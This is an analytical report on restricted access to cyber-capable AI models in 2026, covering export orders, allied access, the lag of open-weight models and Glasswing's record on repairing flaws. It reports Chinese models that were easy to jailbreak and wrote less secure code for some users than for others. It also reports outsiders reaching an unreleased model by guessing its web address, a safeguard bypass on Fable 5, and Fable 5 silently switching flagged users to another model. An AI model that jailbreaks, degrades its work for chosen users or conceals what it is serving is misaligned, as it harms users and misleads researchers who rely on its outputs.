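The European Commission hopes to narrow Europe's gap with its American rivals by adding computing power. Under a February 2025 plan, it wants to raise €20 billion for AI "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. It has since proposed laws to support European cloud, AI and chip companies. Critics say Europe is still years behind, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

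A gigafactory would also be full of American-designed chips, probably Nvidia's, and Washington controls exports of those too. But if an American official stopped the next delivery, the chips already installed would keep working, whereas Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in one evening. It is worth some money to replace a dependence that can fail overnight with one that would take years to cause serious problems, though doing so doesn't produce a model as good as Mythos.

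Time may help Europe more than spending. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without strong safeguards. If so, Europeans could get comparable models elsewhere by the middle of 2027. Those models would still be behind the newest American ones, which matters if attackers have the newest, but defenders may not need the newest models to find ordinary flaws. Anthropic's tests after the recall, in which weaker models matched the Amazon researchers' results, also suggest this.

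China is the obvious source of such a model. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* describes Chinese models as the global default for developers who want open weights. A German cyber agency could download and run one, and Beijing could not withdraw it, but the agency would still have to decide how far to trust it. The institute, an American think tank that wants more American open-weight models, points to independent tests in which Chinese models were far easier to jailbreak and hijack, and several wrote less secure code for some users than for others.

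Washington should worry more about European defenders switching to Chinese software than about Mistral succeeding. If the June order pushed them to switch, it damaged the security interest it was meant to protect. There is no public count of how many have switched, so this harm remains a possibility.

Allies could also host more of America's AI industry. In November, Anthropic was considering Australia as a site for training data centres, according to Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*. David Wroe of the Australian organisation Good Ancestors wanted the United States to build infrastructure in trusted countries, particularly Australia. That would bring jobs and perhaps influence, but it would not secure access, because Anthropic would still be an American company subject to American export law.

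### What became of the scheme by December

Macron said at Evian that he expected progress on access within weeks, and it came on 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the order. But Lutnick did so in return for commitments from Anthropic, and none of the reported terms concerned the G7. The allies' complaints may have made him more willing to settle, though no public evidence shows that they did.

The withdrawal also removed the scheme's immediate purpose, since diplomats had described it as an exemption from the ban, which no longer existed. The underlying problem remained, because Commerce could bring the ban back and Glasswing's foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) also reported on 18 July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. But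 it is harder to get ministers to negotiate an exemption from a rule that might come back than from one in force.

Later meetings dealt with other things:

| Date | Meeting | What it produced | Access to American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 September | G20 innovation ministers, North Carolina | Principles for limiting new regulation | None reported |
| 22 September | Canada's AI minister and his G7 counterparts | Talks on a board to evaluate models | None reported |
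| 20 October | G7 digital ministers, online | Chair's statement on frontier AI security | None reported |
| 15 November | Pax Silica members, San Francisco | Declaration on protecting AI technology | None reported |

The G20 ministers agreed that new rules should cover only gaps in existing law, according to Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations*. This advice on regulating AI companies does not help governments that want to become customers of those companies.

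It is hard to confirm that Macron's September meeting took place. Canada's minister spoke to his counterparts that month, but Jiji Press described the October session as the first gathering of the G7's digital ministers since May. At that session, the ministers agreed to consider common methods for assessing AI risks. This agreement and the chair's call for sharing information resemble a more tentative version of the platform Macron had described, but they no longer include access to models.

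The San Francisco Declaration came closest to a bargain among allies. Its ten signatories agreed to protect sensitive AI technology from "theft, illicit transfer, or acquisition by hostile actors", according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). The allies thereby adopted Washington's concern about diversion. The reported terms do not promise them access to American models in return, although the working groups they set up on AI adoption and security could take up the subject. Japan and Britain signed. Germany and the European Commission were expected to follow, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), which did not list France, Italy or Canada among the actual or expected signatories.

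Under Executive Order 14409, trusted partners get early access to covered models. The order does not exclude allied governments, but the administration has not published the partners' names, so it is unknown whether any ally is among them. Even if Japan's cyber agency were on the list, it would be approved as a customer for only one model and would not be entitled to the next.

Britain's experience in the autumn showed how weak an ally's position is without a written agreement. UK AISI had been testing American models before release for about two years when, in late September, the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation as "because they're American companies". On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request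 to the developers, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). UK AISI lost its access and regained it within weeks, and neither change involved a treaty or published rule.

In mid-November Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who works on AI legislation, was still arguing that Australia and the other Five Eyes countries should get priority access to the best American models. She thought the administration had been wrong to withhold Mythos from them. Wroe welcomed her remarks but said he understood why American companies and officials wanted to be careful about who had such powerful tools.

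## What restricted access gains and what it costs

Project Glasswing and the trusted-partner arrangement in Executive Order 14409 are both meant to give defenders time. While only vetted defenders have the best hacking model, they can find and repair flaws in important software, leaving attackers less to exploit when they get an equally capable model. In its May 2026 update on the project, Anthropic also said that no company, including Anthropic, yet had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to the public. It released Fable 5 to the public 18 days later, with its new classifiers as a safeguard.

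The argument has three premises:

- Defenders use the time to repair flaws, and do not merely find them.
- The model does not leak.
- Attackers do not get an equal model in the meantime.

### How soon attackers get an equal model

A rival model is most dangerous if nobody can control how it is used. By May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete UK AISI's 32-step network attack, as Mythos Preview could. But OpenAI could still block requests and ban users, which no developer can do with an open-weight model.

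UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. The institute's internal tests had found a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The institute measured the lag by matching each open model with a closed one that scored about as well, then counting the months between their releases. It used 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws and breaking encryption, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had been the best models four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind. The seven-month figure comes from the 32-step attack, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5,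 released in November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on that test than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading models for hacking.

Only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level, so the scores mostly reflect skills below that level. UK AISI considered the network attack test weaker evidence, because it has few such tests and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it failed to keep track of a long task. UK AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the real gap may be slightly smaller.

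The larger problem is that the open models matched closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps the institute had seen. The institute warned that its result can't be used to predict when open models will make the same jumps. If the old lag held, an open model would have matched Mythos Preview between early August and early November. The Decoder reported that in a later test by UK AISI and CAISI, another Chinese model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. A model released in the summer would be roughly that far behind if the lag were several months, so the test doesn't settle whether Mythos Preview kept its lead over open models until November.

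Open models are also cheaper to run. At the developers' listed prices, a full run at the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Anthropic's, which may partly make up for the difference in capability.

### What a few months are worth

Suppose a defender repairs a fraction *p* of its remaining known flaws each month. After *t* months, (1 − *p*)^*t* of those flaws are still open. In this invented example, an American bank with access to a restricted model repairs 20% a month, while a small water utility in an allied country has no access and repairs 5%.

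| Repaired each month | Still open after 4 months | Still open after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (the bank) | 41% | 21% |
| 5% (the utility) | 81% | 70% |

A longer restriction period most helps organisations that already have the model. Keeping the model restricted for seven months instead of four halves the share of flaws the bank has left to repair, to 21%. Without access, the utility would need about 30 months to reach that level. If the developer gave the utility access after four months, and the utility then worked as fast as the bank, 42% of its flaws would still be open at the seven-month mark instead of 70%.

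The formula wrongly treats all flaws as equally important. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) noted in November that of roughly 95,000 flaws given official identifiers that year, only about 200 were on CISA's list of exploited flaws. A utility that repaired the few flaws attackers exploit could be safer than a bank that repaired many at random. Repairing 79% of the flaws also does not make the bank 79% safe, because an attacker may need only one way in.

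The formula also assumes that nobody discovers or creates new flaws and that the two defenders are independent. But they may run the same software. If the bank's supplier repairs a flaw, the utility can install the patch without using the model. Until it does, attackers can study the patch to work out how to exploit the flaw, so the repair could leave a slow utility worse off for a while. According to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), Google's researchers found at least one operation in which AI turned a newly released patch into a working attack with no human help.

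Findings can also leak, even if the model does not. In October and November 2026, details of two serious flaws reported by the research firm Calif, one in PHP and one in Java, leaked before the agreed publication dates. According to Hackaday, the maintainers had to rush out their fixes. The formula does not account for such accidents.

### What Glasswing has repaired

The best public figures cover open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Coopersmith (2026) copied an early count to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) updated the dashboard on 2 November. The counts include vulnerabilities found by other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview.

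| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws by November, up from 6% in May. They repaired roughly 3% of the average backlog each month, a slower rate than the invented utility's. The true rate is probably higher, because some reports were false alarms and maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it, but it would have to be about six times this estimate to match the bank's.

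The delay comes mostly from a shortage of people. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the possible flaws by November and judged 94% of them real, but people still have to check the rest, write the reports and design the patches. By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. In October it launched a scanning service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the first 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

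VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, called the repair record "a staggering failure". It counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's ledger, the itemised list behind the dashboard. The ledger had gained 15 fixes since September, while the dashboard's total had risen by 208. Anthropic updates the ledger in batches and withholds details until the disclosure period ends, which may explain some of the difference. By either count, Anthropic is finding possible flaws far faster than anyone is fixing them.

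The company's model also rates the flaws as more serious than they are. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) looked at flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had scored. Claude rated 91.5% of them as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

VulnCheck's other argument is weaker. The company traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic, found that attackers had exploited only two, and concluded that the danger was overstated. But attackers exploit few flaws of any origin. The number would also be low if defenders had repaired the flaws in time, and nobody can count the attacks that Glasswing prevented.

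Companies that repair their own code did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. This is the best evidence that the restricted model adds something, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. But customers of Anthropic's code-scanning service patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy. Having staff who are responsible for the code and can change it seems to matter at least as much as having the best model.

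In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. It pays in credits for using Claude, which will help if maintainers can trust AI to write and test patches. If they still have to review every patch themselves, they also need money for people's time. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, has begun letting some customers install patches that AI agents wrote before its engineers finish reviewing them, which saves time but risks installing a bad patch.

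### Has the model leaked?

Outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that members of a private online group had guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic used for other models. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), and the group still had access two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

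The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks, and nobody has reported that it copied the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access. But its members were hobbyists who wanted to try unreleased models, and they showed a journalist what they had done, whereas a spy would have kept quiet. If guessing an address was enough to get past the restriction, the absence of any known misuse by a hostile state is only mildly reassuring.

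### Who bears the cost

Researchers outside the selected group cannot check what a company claims about a restricted model. Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust its results without publishing the details. The company has since partly addressed this by publishing a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each of thousands of findings. Outsiders can use the hash to confirm later that Anthropic did not alter the description, but they can't use it to tell whether the flaw is real or serious.

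Safeguards can mislead researchers even when they have access to a model. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, when Fable 5's safeguards flagged users for possibly trying to copy the model, the system switched them to Opus 4.8, at first without telling them. A researcher who sent thousands of systematic questions for a study might have been flagged and published Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's. After researchers objected, Anthropic apologised and made those switches visible too.

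Small firms and hospitals have to wait longer for access. In August 2026, Anthropic was still expanding Glasswing to operators of critical infrastructure that met strict security requirements. The requirements are sensible, since a thief could use a badly protected account, but they exclude many of the organisations that most need help. Small software firms lose the most, because they could use Mythos to fix their own products. A hospital mostly runs other people's software, so it needs its suppliers to have the model and its own staff to have time to install the patches. Hackaday reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, and hospital IT departments had to test and install whichever fixes applied to their systems.

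Users abroad can also lose a model they already rely on. Axios reported that the June shutdown had stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies, though no public count exists of flaws left open or attacks missed as a result. Fortune (2026) reported that when access returned, the commerce secretary said his department had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. A foreign ministry that had gone nearly three weeks without the model might reasonably ask what would happen to its access if its interests differed from American ones.

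### The open letter of June 2026

Two days after the shutdown, security researchers and executives published an open letter asking the government to reverse it. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised the letter. It had over 40 signatories on the first evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and nearly 150 by 16 June. The signatories argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. They judged Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, as quoted by SC Media. The reported bypass had only got Fable 5 to review code for security, and the signatories, like Anthropic, said that other models on sale could do the same.

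Stamos also worried about future models, telling Axios that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". If developers believe that a model will be banned for being good at finding flaws, they have a reason to make it worse at this, which would hinder defenders as well as attackers.

Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, had seen this happen with an earlier export rule. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, added "intrusion software" to its list. The wording was so broad that it also covered people who report flaws or help the victims of an attack. Moussouris served on the American expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for them. Unlike most of her fellow signatories, she had also read the disputed Amazon paper.

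flyingpenguin's *FreeFable Says the Mythos Monster They Sold You Is a Mouse*, a blog post by a writer who had long thought the models overrated, was the sharpest reply. It accused many of the same people of arguing the opposite for money nine weeks earlier. Motives aside, the inconsistency needs explaining. There was little reason to restrict Mythos to Glasswing's members unless it is special, in which case the government had more reason to worry than the letter admits.

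The signatories have a partial answer to this, because a model can help defenders a great deal without being far ahead of what attackers already have. Their comparison with GPT-5.5 and the evidence about the Amazon paper both support that position. The blogger thezvi thinks the White House must be able to take a dangerous model offline, but concluded in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that there had been no jailbreak, since Fable 5 had only fixed artificial code when asked to.

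The letter is less convincing when it compares Fable 5 with the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, because the comparison rests on a test of code review. Reviewing code is easier than turning a flaw into a working attack, and in the joint British and American test even the later Kimi K3 was far behind at writing attacks. The letter's comparison would not have reassured an official who worried about models writing attacks.

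But the June order was a poor way to act on such a worry. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* granted that an export control can provide "friction and time". Staged release is worth doing because defenders can use that time, but nearly all of them lost access to both models for the first two weeks of the order. The reply therefore doesn't refute the letter's central complaint.

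### Ways to share more of the benefit

Developers have options between a public launch and access for a short list of partners. Each gives people some of a model's benefits while withholding part of what an attacker would want.

| Design | What people get | Who still goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Public version that refuses advanced cyber requests | The model's other abilities | Defenders who need its hacking skill |
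| Findings without the model | A list of flaws and suggested patches | Organisations that run code they do not own |
| Verified access | The model with fewer safeguards | Teams that are hard to vet |
| Protected research access | The model, for testing and publication | Researchers whom the selectors turn down |

OpenAI used the first design for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said it would limit the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It planned to widen access and loosen the safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. A hospital can immediately use the public version to write letters and ordinary software, but the model may refuse a security engineer there who asks whether an attacker could exploit a particular flaw, just as it would refuse the attacker.

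On 21 August, Anthropic began offering Claude Mythos 5's findings without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting users talk to a model directly, because they can steer it. The company's Claude Security service now runs Mythos 5 over a business customer's code and returns each flaw with a severity rating and a suggested fix. A person must approve the fix, and the customer cannot then ask Mythos to write an attack. Anthropic is also building the model into other companies' security products, which could reach small utilities that would never qualify for Glasswing.

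A list of flaws can still help attackers as well as defenders. The service is meant for code that the customer owns, but Anthropic's announcement does not explain how the company checks ownership. Someone who could submit a popular open-source program would learn of flaws that affect everyone who runs it, and could then ask a less restricted model to write the attack. The design makes misuse harder, and works best if the provider checks whose code it is scanning.

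Verified access suits professionals who need to ask follow-up questions. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program already lets vetted teams use the company's weaker models with fewer safeguards, and in August Anthropic promised to extend the program to Mythos-class models. Vetting is easiest for an established American firm. A two-person consultancy in Wellington may be just as trustworthy but have much less evidence of it, so an allied cyber agency could vouch for it. The agency would share the blame if the consultancy misused the model.

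None of these arrangements is designed for a researcher who wants to test the developer's claims. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour, under which AI companies would promise not to sue or suspend people who test their models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. If a model is restricted, researchers would also need access to it. The developer could let them run tests on its own computers, give them full records of the results and allow them to publish after a fixed delay, so that it has time to fix any flaws. Researchers studying hacking skill would see some dangerous answers, so the developer would have good reason to vet these researchers. But researchers who need the developer's permission for their next study have a reason to be lenient in this one, so it would be better if a body such as UK AISI chose them.
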